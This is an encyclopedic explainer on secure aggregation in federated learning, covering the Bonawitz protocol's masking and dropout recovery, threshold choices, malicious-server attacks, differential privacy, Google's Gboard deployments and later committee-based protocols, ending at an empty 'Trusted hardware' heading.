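# Secure aggregation in federated learning

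## What secure aggregation is for

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets a server learn the sum of many private vectors and nothing else about them. It is mainly used in federated learning, where many devices train one shared model and send the server changes to the model instead of their raw data. Cryptographers had worked on private sums for years, but the version that suits phones comes from Google. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), a short workshop paper, outlined it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) then gave the full design, known here as the 2017 protocol, with security proofs and timings. Google later used secure aggregation to train models for its phone keyboard, Gboard.

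### One round of federated learning

The best training data for a keyboard that suggests the next word is what people type on their phones, which includes passwords and private messages. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed leaving the text on the phones and training the model there. Typed text suits this well because the word the user typed next is the right answer, so no one has to label the data.

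At the start of a round, a server sends the current model, a long list of numbers called parameters, to a random subset of the available phones. Each of these phones, called clients, makes a few training passes over its own text, adjusting the parameters to make the words its user typed more probable. It sends back its model update, the difference between the new parameters and the old ones. The server averages the updates, giving a client with 200 training examples twice the weight of a client with 100, and applies the average to the model. The next round then starts with other phones. McMahan and colleagues named this procedure FederatedAveraging. They expected phones to take part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and in only a few rounds a day.

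### What a single update gives away

The text stays on the phone, but the update depends on it, sometimes very directly. McMahan and colleagues noted in a footnote that if a simple model takes word counts as its input, the non-zero entries of the gradient (the vector that determines how training changes each parameter) correspond exactly to the words the user entered. Many neural networks have the same weakness because they keep separate parameters for each word in the vocabulary, and training changes those parameters only if the word occurred.

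Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, tried this on the next-word model that they extracted from Gboard. Their attack looks at the last layer, which has one bias parameter for each of the 9,502 vocabulary entries. For word k, the gradient of that parameter is a sum over all positions in the text:

gradient for k = Σ (predicted probability of k − 1 if k is the word typed there, − 0 otherwise)

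The sum is positive if the user never typed k, because every term is positive, and usually negative if they did, because the −1 outweighs the other terms. The attacker therefore subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and checks the signs. After one training step on the sentence "learning online is not so private", exactly six entries had the sign that indicates a typed word, one for each word in the sentence. To recover the word order, Suliman and Leith used the updated model to generate sentences from only the recovered words, and kept those whose probability under the model had risen sharply with the update. Word recovery worked about as well with 16 sentences on the phone as with 256. The reconstructed sentences improved when the phone trained for longer, because the model then fitted the text more closely.

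Larger models are vulnerable too. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) attacked updates to Gemma-3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. They recovered about 99% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) from an unprotected update on one 16-token sequence, and about 92% from a batch of eight such sequences. They still recovered 71% of the single sequence when the update contained Gaussian noise too weak to reduce the model's accuracy much. Knowing the batch size and the length of each sequence helps their attacker. The attack weakens as the number of tokens behind a gradient approaches the width of the model's internal vectors, so it works best on a single client's update, which plain federated learning exposes. Kalikman and colleagues did not test the attack against secure aggregation.

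### The ideal: a trusted party that only adds

If everyone trusted some third party, each client could send it a vector, and the party could publish the sum and delete everything else. Secure aggregation replaces this party with messages between the clients and the server. It is a form of secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a function of their inputs without revealing those inputs to one another.

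Cryptographers define security in MPC by comparison with such a trusted party. According to *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols*, the definitions share the aim that running the protocol should be "just as good" as the idealized process. Lindell, in *Secure Multiparty Computation*, splits this aim into privacy, which means that parties learn only their output, and correctness, which means that the output is right. Bonawitz and colleagues proved privacy for the 2017 protocol by constructing a simulator, an efficient program that receives the sum, the record of who dropped out and the inputs of any clients working with the server, but no other client's vector. The simulator produces messages that no efficient test can distinguish from the real ones, so whatever the server can work out from the real messages, it could have worked out from that information. They did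 not prove correctness against cheating clients, who can still spoil the result by submitting absurd values.

In practice, the ideal party adds only the vectors of clients that stay long enough, and it publishes nothing if fewer than a set threshold remain. It does not limit what the sum reveals. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), calls hiding the individual vectors input confidentiality and limiting what the sum reveals output privacy. Output privacy can fail even when input confidentiality holds. For example, *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack that recovers text from updates already added together.

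FederatedAveraging needs only a sum, even though it computes a weighted average. A client with n examples and average gradient g submits the pair (n, n·g). Suppose one client has 100 examples and a gradient of 0.2 for some parameter, and another has 300 examples and a gradient of 0.6. They submit (100, 20) and (300, 180). The server receives the sum, (400, 200), and divides 200 by 400 to get the correct weighted average, 0.5, without learning either client's gradient or number of examples. With thousands of clients, the server learns that somebody typed a given word but not who typed it.

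How much protection secure aggregation gives depends on how the server behaves. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but analyzes every message it receives. This describes a company whose staff might look through the logs, or whose logs might leak. A malicious server may also break the protocol, for instance by falsely telling some clients that a phone has dropped out, or by inventing clients. Either kind may collude with some of the real clients. The 2017 paper has a variant with less overhead for the honest-but-curious case and one with an extra round of messages for the malicious case.

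### What phones demand of a protocol

Bonawitz and colleagues derived their requirements from the phone setting, and these requirements explain most of the design. The vectors are long because a neural network may have millions of parameters, and users on metered plans pay for every byte. The designers therefore allowed at most twice the traffic of sending the vector unprotected. Some of the extra traffic comes from the protocol's arithmetic, which uses whole numbers that wrap around at some limit, like hours on a clock. The limit must exceed the largest possible sum, so if 1,024 clients each hold 16-bit entries, every entry must be sent as a 26-bit number.

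Phones can also drop out at any point in a round because they lose their connection or come off the charger, and the server cannot predict which ones will. A protocol that needs every phone to finish would rarely complete a round.

Phones also cannot normally contact each other directly, so every message between two clients passes through the server, which may be the party the message needs to stay secret from. Encryption solves only part of this problem, because a phone has no built-in way to check that a key relayed by the server belongs to another phone. In the 2016 paper, Bonawitz and colleagues accepted that a malicious server could exploit the key exchange and argued that outsiders could audit that small piece of code. The 2017 version designed to withstand malicious servers instead assumes a public key infrastructure, a register that ties each key to an identity.

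Finally, the participants change from round to round. The 2016 paper gives 10,000 clients drawn from 10 million users as a plausible scale for one training step. Two phones that take part in the same round will probably not both be in the next one, so clients cannot set up keys once and reuse them for months.

### Building blocks and earlier attempts

The 2017 protocol hides, or masks, each vector by adding random numbers to it. If the random numbers are uniform and the addition wraps around, the masked vector is also uniformly random and reveals nothing about the original. Two clients can share a random vector, called a pairwise mask, which one adds and the other subtracts, so it cancels in the sum. Three standard tools make this practical.

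- **Diffie-Hellman key agreement** lets two parties arrive at a shared secret over a channel that others can read. Each picks a secret number, a or b, and publishes g^a or g^b in a suitable mathematical group. Both can then compute g^(ab), but an eavesdropper who sees only the published values cannot feasibly do so.
- **A pseudorandom generator** stretches a short random seed into a long vector that looks random to anyone without the seed. Two clients therefore need to agree only on a seed, not on a million separate numbers.
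- **Shamir secret sharing** splits a secret into n pieces so that any t of them restore it and t − 1 reveal nothing. The secret is the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree t − 1, and each piece is another point on its curve.

*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes a design for hospital brain recordings that still combines these three tools with authenticated encryption, which keeps the server from reading or altering the pieces it relays.

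Each older method failed at least one of the requirements. General-purpose multiparty computation can compute any function, including sums. Its variants based on garbled circuits (encrypted versions of a logic circuit) suit two or three parties, not hundreds. Variants based on secret sharing can handle hundreds of parties and survive dropouts, but each client must send a piece as long as its whole vector to many others, so 50 recipients require 50 times the upload. Splitting the work among several servers would reduce the upload, but it requires independent operators who do not collude, and Bonawitz and colleagues were designing for a single service provider.

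Dining-cryptographers networks, a technique for sending anonymous messages, already used masks that cancel in pairs, but if one participant leaves before sending its message, the others must start again. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add numbers while they are still encrypted, but the schemes that tolerated dropouts were too slow for long vectors or relied on a trusted party to hand out the keys.

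The closest precursor came from electricity metering. In *DREAM*, Acs and Castelluccia (2012) aimed to let a supplier learn a neighbourhood's total consumption but not any household's. Their meters derive pairwise masks from Diffie-Hellman keys, and if a meter fails, the others reveal the masks they shared with it. Acs and Castelluccia recognised that a dishonest supplier could falsely claim that a working meter had failed, collect its masks and uncover its reading. They largely prevented this by having each meter add a second random number of its own, called a self-mask, and reveal it only in a later message, combined with the missing pairwise masks.

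Only the meter has its self-mask, so if it fails between the two messages, nobody can remove the mask and the whole sum is lost. Acs and Castelluccia considered this very unlikely, which is reasonable for a device wired into a wall but not for a phone. For model updates, the second message would also be about as long as the first, which would nearly double the traffic and give phones more time to drop out. The 2017 protocol keeps both kinds of mask and has each client secret-share what the others would need to remove them.

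### Differential privacy

None of this limits what the finished sum reveals about a person. Differential privacy does, by bounding how much one person's data can change the result. Take two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data, and a randomized procedure M. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

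A small ε means strong protection. δ is a small allowance for failure, which Capano and colleagues put at far less than one divided by the number of records. Acs and Castelluccia explain ε, when δ is zero, with the example of someone who wants to know whether Alice has cancer, thinks the odds are even, and already knows everything else in the database. After seeing the published count, that person guesses correctly with probability at most 1/(1 + e^−ε), which is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 88% for ε = 2.

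Record-level protection covers a single training example, perhaps one sentence, while user-level protection covers everything a user contributed. User-level protection is more meaningful for a keyboard. To achieve it, the system clips each client's update to a maximum size and adds random noise in proportion to that maximum.

Training takes many rounds, and each round uses up some privacy. Adding up the ε of every round gives a valid but very pessimistic total. Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a related definition with a single parameter usually written ρ, gives a tighter total over many rounds. As with ε, a smaller ρ means stronger privacy.

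Secure aggregation also reduces how much noise clients must add for differential privacy. If clients distrust the server and send their updates unmasked, each must add enough noise to protect its own update, and all this noise accumulates in the sum. With secure aggregation, each client can add a small share of the noise, so that only the total has the full amount. This is called distributed differential privacy. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that aggregating in groups of 1,024 could make the noise in the final average 32 times smaller (the square root of 1,024) for the same ε and δ. Because a client's share is too small to protect its own update, the guarantee against the server depends on the masks as well as the noise.

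## Running the 2017 protocol when clients drop out

If every client finishes the 2017 protocol, the server can easily compute the sum from the masked vectors. If some clients drop out, the server needs help to remove the masks they left behind, and that help must not reveal any client's vector.

Suppose client A holds 5, B holds 7 and C holds 9. The server should learn their sum, 21. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 99.

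### From one mask to two

Suppose first that the clients use only pairwise masks. A and B share 30, A and C share 80, and B and C share 45. In each pair, the client with the earlier letter adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

- A sends 5 + 30 + 80 = 115, which wraps to 15.
- B sends 7 − 30 + 45 = 22.
- C sends 9 − 80 − 45 = −116, which wraps to 84.

The messages add up to 121, which is 21 modulo 100, as it should be. But if C's phone loses its connection before sending, the server has only 15 + 22 = 37. The sum of A's and B's inputs is 12. The extra 25 is 80 + 45 modulo 100, the two masks that C's message would have cancelled.

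In the 2017 protocol, each client secret-shares the private key behind its pairwise masks before it sends any data. Any t of the clients can later restore C's key, even if others leave in the meantime. From that key and the other clients' public keys, the server computes 80 and 45 and corrects 37 to 12. A and B could instead tell the server which masks they shared with C, but if B dropped out before answering, A would have to reveal another mask, and so on. Bonawitz and colleagues noted that recovery could then take as many extra rounds as there are clients.

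This repair can expose C's input, because C may only have been slow. If C's message, 84, arrives after the server has rebuilt C's key, the server can add back 80 and 45 to get 209, which reduces to 9, C's input. An honest server could end up in this position by accident, and a malicious one could cause it by falsely reporting a dropout, as Acs and Castelluccia feared electricity suppliers might.

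Their remedy, the self-mask, closes the gap here too. Let A add 12, B add 61 and C add 27, and let each client secret-share its self-mask as well:

- A sends 5 + 12 + 30 + 80 = 127, which wraps to 27.
- B sends 7 + 61 − 30 + 45 = 83.
- C sends 9 + 27 − 80 − 45 = −89, which wraps to 11.

If all three messages arrive, they add up to 121, which is 21 modulo 100. The server still has to subtract the self-masks, but these happen to total 100, which counts as 0, so the result stays at 21. With almost any other self-masks, the total before subtraction would have been meaningless.

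If C drops out, the server adds the masked values from A and B and gets 27 + 83 = 110, which wraps to 10 modulo 100. The remaining clients help it recover A's and B's self-masks (12 + 61 = 73) and C's key, which it uses to compute the pairwise masks that no longer cancel (80 + 45 = 125). The server then subtracts both totals, and 10 − 73 − 125 = −188 wraps to 12, the sum of A's and B's inputs.

If C's message then arrives late, the server can add 125 to 11 and get 36, which is C's input plus its self-mask, 9 + 27. The self-mask could have been any number, so the server learns nothing about the 9 from this sum. The other clients hold shares of C's self-mask, but an honest client never reveals both kinds of share for the same client. A and B have already revealed their shares of C's key, so they refuse to reveal their shares of its self-mask.

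In general, client u sends

y_u = x_u + PRG(b_u) + Σ_{v after u} PRG(s_{u,v}) − Σ_{v before u} PRG(s_{u,v})  (mod R)

Here x_u is the client's vector, b_u is the random seed of its self-mask, and s_{u,v} is the secret seed that u and v derive from their Diffie-Hellman keys. PRG is the pseudorandom generator that turns each seed into a mask. The first sum runs over the clients that come after u in a fixed order, and the second runs over those that come before it. R is the number at which the arithmetic wraps, which is 100 in the example.

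### The rounds in order

The masks work on whole numbers, but model updates consist of fractions, so each client first clips its values to a fixed range, scales them and rounds them. For example, the workflow in Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, by default clips each value to between −8 and 8 and maps it to one of about 4.2 million (2²²) whole numbers (*Source code for flwr.server.workflow.secure_aggregation.secagg_workflow*). The masks range up to 2³², which leaves room for the sum of 1,024 such values.

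The protocol then runs as follows:

1. **Advertise keys.** Each client creates two Diffie-Hellman key pairs, one for pairwise masks and one for encrypting messages to other clients. It sends both public keys to the server, which waits for at least t clients and then sends the full list to all of them.
2. **Share keys.** Each client picks the seed of its self-mask. It splits this seed and its private mask key into shares, encrypts one share of each for every other client on the list, and sends them to the server to pass on.
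3. **Send masked input.** The shares that reach a client tell it who is still taking part. It applies pairwise masks for those clients only, adds its self-mask and sends the result.
4. **Consistency check (malicious server only).** The server sends out the list of clients whose masked vectors it has received. Each client signs the list, and the server passes the signatures on to the others.
5. **Unmask.** For every client on the list, the others send their shares of the self-mask seed. For every client that shared keys but sent no vector, they send their shares of the mask key. Once t clients have answered, the server can remove the remaining masks.

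Each client needs two key pairs because the server may learn a dropped client's mask key. If the same key also encrypted the shares in the second round, the server could decrypt the shares of that client's self-mask from the messages it had relayed and remove that mask too.

The effect of a dropout depends on its timing. If a client leaves before sending its shares, the others never apply masks for it, and the server has nothing to repair. If it leaves after sending its shares but before sending its masked vector, the server must rebuild its key and remove its pairwise masks from the total. Once the vector has arrived, the client can disconnect and its data will still count, if at least t others stay to the end. For this reason, *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019), which describes Google's production system, calls the masked-input round the commit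 phase. Either the sum includes every client that completes this round, or the whole aggregation fails.

Implementers therefore have to decide when the phones train. In the message sequence of Flower's *Secure Aggregation Protocols*, clients train after sharing keys and before sending masked vectors, so a phone that drops out during training does so at the worst time for the server. Flower's workflow also waits for a reply to every message, with no time limit by default, so an operator who expects dropouts should set one.

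Clients need fresh keys and seeds for the next training round because the server may have rebuilt some of the old mask keys. Also, if a client used the same masks twice, the server could subtract one message from the other to get the change in the client's vector.

Dropouts also weaken distributed differential privacy, because the sum lacks the noise that the missing clients would have added. Capano and colleagues point out that the remaining clients must still supply enough noise. If each of 1,000 clients adds one thousandth of the required noise variance and 333 drop out, the sum has only about two thirds of that variance. Each client can add extra noise to allow for dropouts, but then the sum is noisier than necessary when every client stays.

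### Setting the threshold

The threshold t determines how many clients can drop out and how few a sum can include. Against an honest-but-curious server, the proof by Bonawitz and colleagues requires only that fewer than t clients collude with it. Security against a malicious server requires more, because the server can tell some clients that C has dropped out and others that C is still there. The first group would send shares of C's key, and the second would send shares of C's self-mask. With t shares of each, the server could recover C's vector.

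To prevent this, t must be high enough that the server cannot collect both sets. It needs 2t shares in all. Each honest client gives it one share concerning C, and each colluding client can give it both. With n clients, of which c collude, the server can therefore get at most (n − c) + 2c = n + c shares, and the protocol is safe if

2t > n + c

For 1,000 clients and a server acting alone, a threshold of t = 501 is enough, because the server would need 1,002 shares and can get only 1,000. Up to 499 clients can drop out, and every sum contains at least 501 inputs.

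If the server may collude with up to 333 of the clients, t must be 667. The server would then need 1,334 shares but could get only 1,333. With this threshold, at most 333 clients may drop out. In the worst case, the sum contains 667 inputs, 333 of them from colluding clients. The server can subtract those to get the sum of the 334 honest inputs.

A higher threshold protects better against collusion but causes more rounds to fail. In Flower, the operator can set it either as a number or as a proportion of the selected clients. A proportion is convenient when the group size varies, but it can leave very few clients' inputs in the sum. With 30 clients, the same two-thirds rule gives t = 21, allows for nine colluding clients and guarantees only 12 honest inputs.

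### Invented clients and conflicting lists

The counting argument depends on the other clients being real. A malicious server could pick one real phone and simulate every other client, sending the phone public keys it had generated itself. The phone would encrypt all the shares of its secrets for these fake clients. The server could then decrypt the shares, rebuild both kinds of mask and read the phone's vector, whatever the threshold.

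In the malicious case, Bonawitz and colleagues assume a public key infrastructure to prevent the server from forging or altering messages between honest clients. Each client registers a signing key and signs the two public keys it advertises, and the other clients check the signatures before they share anything. The server can still withhold messages between honest clients. The alternative is to trust the server with the key exchange, as the 2016 version did.

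The infrastructure depends on its registration process, because any invented phone that the server can register counts as a colluding client in the formula above. An operator who sets t = 667 for 1,000 clients relies on registration to keep the total number of invented and colluding clients to at most 333.

A lying server can also give every client a different list of who dropped out. This attack works even if the server never obtains both masks of any one client. With 1,000 clients and t = 501, each list can include up to 499 clients, so the server could collect up to 499,000 key shares. Rebuilding a key takes 501 shares, so that is enough to recover the mask keys of 996 clients. All the lists would omit the other four, so the server would also obtain their self-masks. It could then remove every mask from those four clients' vectors except the pairwise masks they share with each other, which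 cancel when the vectors are added, and learn the sum of just four vectors.

The consistency check stops this attack. A client releases no shares until it has seen t valid signatures on the same list it signed. Two different lists would need 2t signatures in total, but the server can collect at most n + c because honest clients sign only one list. The 2016 workshop version by Bonawitz and colleagues had no such check and needed higher thresholds: two thirds of the clients against a server that lies about dropouts, and four fifths if the server could also read some clients' memory.

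Dropouts also make the security proof harder, because a malicious server can wait until it has seen the masked vectors before deciding whom to drop. The simulator in the proof must therefore produce convincing masked vectors before it knows which sum they have to match. The 2017 proof solves this with the random oracle model, which treats a cryptographic function as if it were perfectly random and lets the simulator set some of its outputs afterwards.

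It matters which variant an implementation contains, because the 2017 proof for a malicious server covers only the one with a consistency check. Flower's documented sequence goes straight from collecting masked vectors to unmasking, so the proof does not cover it. Even the full variant protects only privacy. Malicious clients can still submit false inputs, or send malformed messages that make so many other clients abort that the server gets no sum.

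### What the protocol costs

Bonawitz and colleagues calculated the traffic for 1,024 clients, each with a vector of 2²⁰ (about a million) entries at 16 bits per entry. Such a vector takes up 2.1 megabytes unprotected. With the protocol, each client transfers about 3.6 megabytes, or 1.73 times as much. Most of the increase comes from using 26 bits per entry instead of 16 so that the sum fits, which alone makes the vector 1.63 times as large. The keys and shares add only about 0.11 times the unprotected size.

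That small addition depends on the number of clients, not the length of the vector, so it matters more for large groups with short vectors. With 16,384 clients and the same million entries, traffic rises to 3.62 times the unprotected amount, well above the designers' limit of two. With the same number of clients and 16 million entries, it falls to 1.98 times.

Dropouts hardly affect traffic, but they greatly increase the server's computing time. "Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning" reports timings for a single-threaded Java prototype of the honest-but-curious variant, with vectors of 100,000 entries. In these tests, the missing clients dropped out after sharing keys and before sending their vectors, which is when a dropout adds the most work for the server. The times exclude network delays.

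| Clients | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 seconds | 62 seconds | 143 seconds |
| 1,000 | 5 seconds | 181 seconds | 414 seconds |

Almost all of this time goes into expanding seeds into masks. The server expands one seed for the self-mask of each client that stays. For each client that drops out, it expands one seed per surviving client, because each survivor's message contains a pairwise mask that the missing client's message would have cancelled. With 500 clients and no dropouts, the server makes 500 expansions. If 50 clients leave, it makes 50 × 450 = 22,500 for the pairwise masks and 450 for the self-masks, 46 times as many as with no dropouts. If 150 leave, the total is 52,850, which is 2.3 times the total for 50 dropouts, and the measured time grew by the same factor. Using a faster pseudorandom generator or spreading the work over several processors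 would shorten all these times.

Clients do much less work than the server. Each needed 0.85 seconds of computing in a group of 500 and 1.7 seconds in a group of 1,000, and these times changed little when other clients dropped out. In a separate test between distant data centers, a complete run with 500 clients and almost no dropouts took the server about 15 seconds, including network delays and waiting for clients.

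The middle column of the table is closest to what Google later saw in its production system, where an average of 6% to 10% of phones dropped out. The server typically selected 130% of the number of phones it needed, partly to make up for these dropouts. Bonawitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that a single secure aggregation could handle only hundreds of phones, because the server's work grows with the square of the number of clients. Later protocols reduce the work. In the comparison in *DisAgg* (2026), a client's computation under one of them, SecAgg+, grows only with the logarithm of the group size for a vector of fixed length.

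## Choosing a protocol, and what Google has deployed

Keeping groups small is the simplest way to limit the server's work in the 2017 protocol. Later protocols give each client fewer masks, or replace pairwise masks so that phones don't have to wait for one another. Google has used several of these approaches and has since added special hardware.

### Small groups in Google's 2019 system

The production system that Bonawitz and colleagues described in 2019 could run training rounds with tens of thousands of phones, far more than one secure aggregation could handle. It therefore split the phones into groups, and a separate server process ran the protocol for each group. Another process then added the group sums without secure aggregation.

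Splitting 5,000 phones into ten groups of 500, for example, reduces the number of pairs that share a mask from about 12.5 million to 1.25 million. But the server then sees ten sums of 500 updates instead of one sum of 5,000. Each training task had a minimum group size. Anyone judging such a system needs to know that minimum, because the size of the whole round is a poor measure of how well a single update is hidden.

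Secure aggregation was also optional. When it was off, the server processes received readable updates, added them up in memory and never wrote them to disk. Turning it on meant that even someone who could read that memory would find only masked updates. A company that says it uses federated learning may therefore not be using secure aggregation.

### Fewer masks per client

In 2020, James Bell, Kallista Bonawitz and three colleagues published SecAgg+, which removes most of the pairwise masks. As Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023) explain in *Flamingo*, each client picks some other clients at random, and two clients become neighbors if either picked the other. A client has pairwise masks only with its neighbors, and it gives shares of its mask key and self-mask seed only to them.

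The pairwise masks still cancel regardless of which clients are neighbors, but privacy depends on those connections. After the server removes the self-masks, only the pairwise masks hide the individual vectors, and a colluding client can give the server every mask it shares with its neighbors.

Suppose clients A, B, C and D form a ring, and each shares a mask with each of its two neighbors. If B and D collude with the server, the server can remove every mask from A's message and read A's vector. If only B colludes, A still shares an unknown mask with D, and D shares another with C. The server can cancel these masks only by adding the messages from A, C and D, so it learns only the sum of their vectors.

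The same holds for larger groups if a chain of unknown masks links all the honest clients. In a random network, such a chain almost certainly exists even if each client's number of neighbors grows only with the logarithm of the group size. Each client also needs enough neighbors that the surviving ones can rebuild its secrets but the colluding ones cannot.

Having each client share seeds with only a limited set of neighbors, instead of with every other client, saves the most work when clients drop out. If 100 of 1,000 clients leave before sending their vectors, the server in the 2017 protocol expands 90,900 seeds into masks. If each client had 60 neighbors, the server would expand only about 6,300.

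But the protection against a malicious server is weaker. Ma and colleagues point out that such a server can split the clients into subsets and learn the sum of each. If a fifth of 5,000 clients drop out and another fifth collude, the server could learn two separate sums.

### The Gboard models

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), a Google white paper, reports that the neighbor-based protocol greatly reduces traffic and computation. Google used secure aggregation to train a small model that decides, key by key, when to trigger a correction, and launched the model for English users. It performed about as well as one trained without secure aggregation.

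*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported on more than twenty language models. Only two of them, the next-word models for US English (launched in June 2023) and for Spanish in Spain, combined differential privacy with secure aggregation. For models trained without secure aggregation, Google relied on access controls, code review and a policy of not logging individual updates.

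Xu and colleagues trained each of the two next-word models with and without secure aggregation. In the table, ρ is the zCDP privacy measure, and a smaller ρ means stronger privacy.

| Model | Secure aggregation | Rounds | ρ | Most contributions from one phone | Fewest rounds between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English | No | 2,800 | 1.31 | 7 | 371 |
| US English | Yes | 1,360 | 0.25 | 2 | 622 |
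| Spanish (Spain) | No | 1,900 | 0.35 | 3 | 526 |
| Spanish (Spain) | Yes | 1,750 | 0.52 | 4 | 349 |

With secure aggregation, ρ improved for US English but got worse for Spanish, both because of the training setup. All four runs used the same noise setting and required at least 6,500 clients per round, so ρ depended mainly on the number of rounds and how often the same phone took part. For US English, the team made phones wait 144 hours between contributions in the run with secure aggregation, compared with 48 hours in the run without it. For Spanish, the wait was 144 hours in both runs, but phones returned after fewer rounds with secure aggregation, which would happen if each round took longer.

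Xu and colleagues found training with secure aggregation "notably slower". They suggested that it needed fewer rounds because the system setup brought more clients into each round. In live tests, models trained with secure aggregation predicted words about as well as those trained without it.

Google's two accounts differ on whether phones added noise. The white paper describes the US English model as combining secure aggregation with distributed differential privacy, in which phones add noise too. Xu and colleagues describe only the server adding noise, in which case it would see the exact sum of each round.

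### One message per client

Even with fewer neighbors, a client must wait for them to check in and send their public keys before it can compute its pairwise masks. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ten suitable phones check in every second. At that rate, gathering 10,000 phones takes over 15 minutes, and the first may be gone before the last arrive.

Their protocol, Willow, lets each client send a single message whenever it is ready and then leave. It relies on a committee, which can be a small group of clients:

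1. **Set up the committee.** Each member creates a private and a public key and secret-shares the private key with the other members. The server adds the public keys together to form one committee key.
2. **Encrypt and send.** Each client picks a short random key and encrypts its vector with it. It then encrypts the short key with the committee key and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the client knows the short key without revealing it.
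3. **Add.** The server checks each proof. It adds up the encrypted vectors and, separately, the encrypted keys.
4. **Verify (malicious server only).** A group of verifiers, who may also be the committee members, checks that the total includes each client's key at most once. Without this step, the server could ask the committee to decrypt a single client's key.
5. **Decrypt.** The committee decrypts the sum of the keys, and the server uses it to decrypt the sum of the vectors.

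This works because adding the encrypted vectors also adds the keys. A client encrypts a value x as

c = a·k + t·e + x

where k is its key, a is a public number, e is a small random error, and t is a public number larger than any possible sum. Take a = 123 and t = 100, and let the three clients from the earlier example hold 5, 7 and 9 again:

- A picks k = 2 and e = 1, and sends 246 + 100 + 5 = 351.
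- B picks k = 3 and e = −1, and sends 369 − 100 + 7 = 276.
- C picks k = 1 and e = 2, and sends 123 + 200 + 9 = 332.

The messages add up to 959. The committee tells the server that the keys add up to 6, so the server subtracts 6 × 123 = 738 and gets 221. 221 modulo 100 is 21, the correct sum.

Such small numbers would be easy to crack, so Willow uses long polynomials whose coefficients wrap around at a large modulus. Its secrecy depends on the ring learning with errors (Ring-LWE) assumption, which says roughly that nobody can feasibly tell a·k plus a small error from random data. Ring-LWE belongs to structured lattice cryptography, which uses extra algebraic structure to save space and time. If someone later broke the assumption for Willow's parameters, a server that had kept the uploads could decrypt them.

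The zero-knowledge proofs prevent an attack by a client colluding with the server. Without them, such a client could take the encrypted keys of everyone who had reported so far and submit the negative of their sum as its own encrypted key. If one more client then reported, the total would equal that client's key, and the server could read that client's vector. Requiring each client to prove it knows its own key prevents this. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) found a gap in the original security argument and showed that the proofs need a stronger property, called simulation extractability, so anyone implementing Willow should check that their proof system has it.

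The proofs also account for most of the computing time. For a vector of 100,000 entries, a client takes 8.5 milliseconds to encrypt the vector and up to 1.8 seconds to make the proof, though a phone can make the proof before it has any data to send. The client uploads 494 kilobytes. The server takes up to 407 milliseconds per client to check the proof, but only 0.04 milliseconds to add the encrypted vector. Flamingo, an earlier committee protocol, needs about 2.5 milliseconds of server time per client. However, Willow's server can check many proofs in parallel, and Bell-Clark and colleagues estimated that aggregating vectors from a million clients would cost less than 50 US cents in computing time, even with ten million entries per vector.

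Committee members handle only keys, so their work does not depend on the length of the vectors. In tests with 100 members, each sent or received 124 kilobytes. The privacy guarantee holds only if fewer than half of the members collude with the server. The verifiers' total work grows with the number of clients, a problem that Hafezi and colleagues addressed in WillowFold. For eight million clients, WillowFold's proof is smaller than 60 kilobytes and takes less than a second to check.

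### Other committee protocols

Flamingo keeps pairwise masks but sets up the secrets behind them only once per training session. Clients derive new masks from those secrets each round, and a committee helps the server remove them. In a test on images of handwritten characters, Ma and colleagues trained a model in about 40 minutes, versus roughly three and a half hours with SecAgg+. However, Flamingo needs a fixed list of clients with registered keys, so new phones cannot join during training.

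In *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024), committee members also send just one message each. Each client masks its vector using a pseudorandom generator that, given the sum of several seeds, outputs the sum of their masks, apart from small errors. The client gives each committee member a share of its seed. Each member adds up the shares it receives and sends the total to the server, which recovers the sum of the seeds and removes all the masks at once.

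OPA can use a new committee for every sum. Willow's designers say its committee can reuse its keys, but Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou doubt this because the server learns the private keys of members who drop out. Developers can already use Flower to try a one-message scheme from the same JPMorgan team, built from the same components. Flower describes a test with only ten training clients, far fewer than a phone deployment would have.

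In *DisAgg*, from researchers at Samsung and a Greek institute, clients secret-share their whole updates, without masks, among the committee members, who add them. For 100,000 clients with 100,000 entries each, this was 4.6 times as fast as OPA, but committee members have to download much more data. With a million clients and a million entries, the fastest setting would have each member download over 12 gigabytes, compared with about 32 megabytes in OPA. A larger committee could reduce this to 269 megabytes per member and still be at least three times as fast as OPA. Even 269 megabytes is a lot for a phone, so DisAgg is better suited to committees with fast, unmetered connections.

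The table compares the versions for an honest-but-curious server.

| Protocol | Rounds of messages | Work per committee member | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | 4 for the one-time setup, then 3 per sum | Grows with the number of clients | Fixed list of clients with registered keys; less than a third of the committee drops out or colludes |
| Willow | 1 for clients; 1 for committee setup and 2 for decryption | Grows with the logarithm of the number of clients | Less than half of the committee colludes; Ring-LWE |
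| OPA | 1 for clients, then 1 for the committee | Grows with the logarithm of the number of clients, according to its designers, but linearly according to DisAgg's | Registered keys or authenticated channels; less than a third of the committee drops out or colludes |
| DisAgg | 3 | Grows with both the number of clients and the vector length | Colluding committee members stay below a set threshold |

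Newer designs reduce the committee's work further. *Lighthouse* (Garg, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) keeps it constant regardless of the number of clients or the length of the vectors. With 1,024 clients, the server sends the committee less than a hundredth as much data as in Flamingo or Willow.

### Trusted hardware

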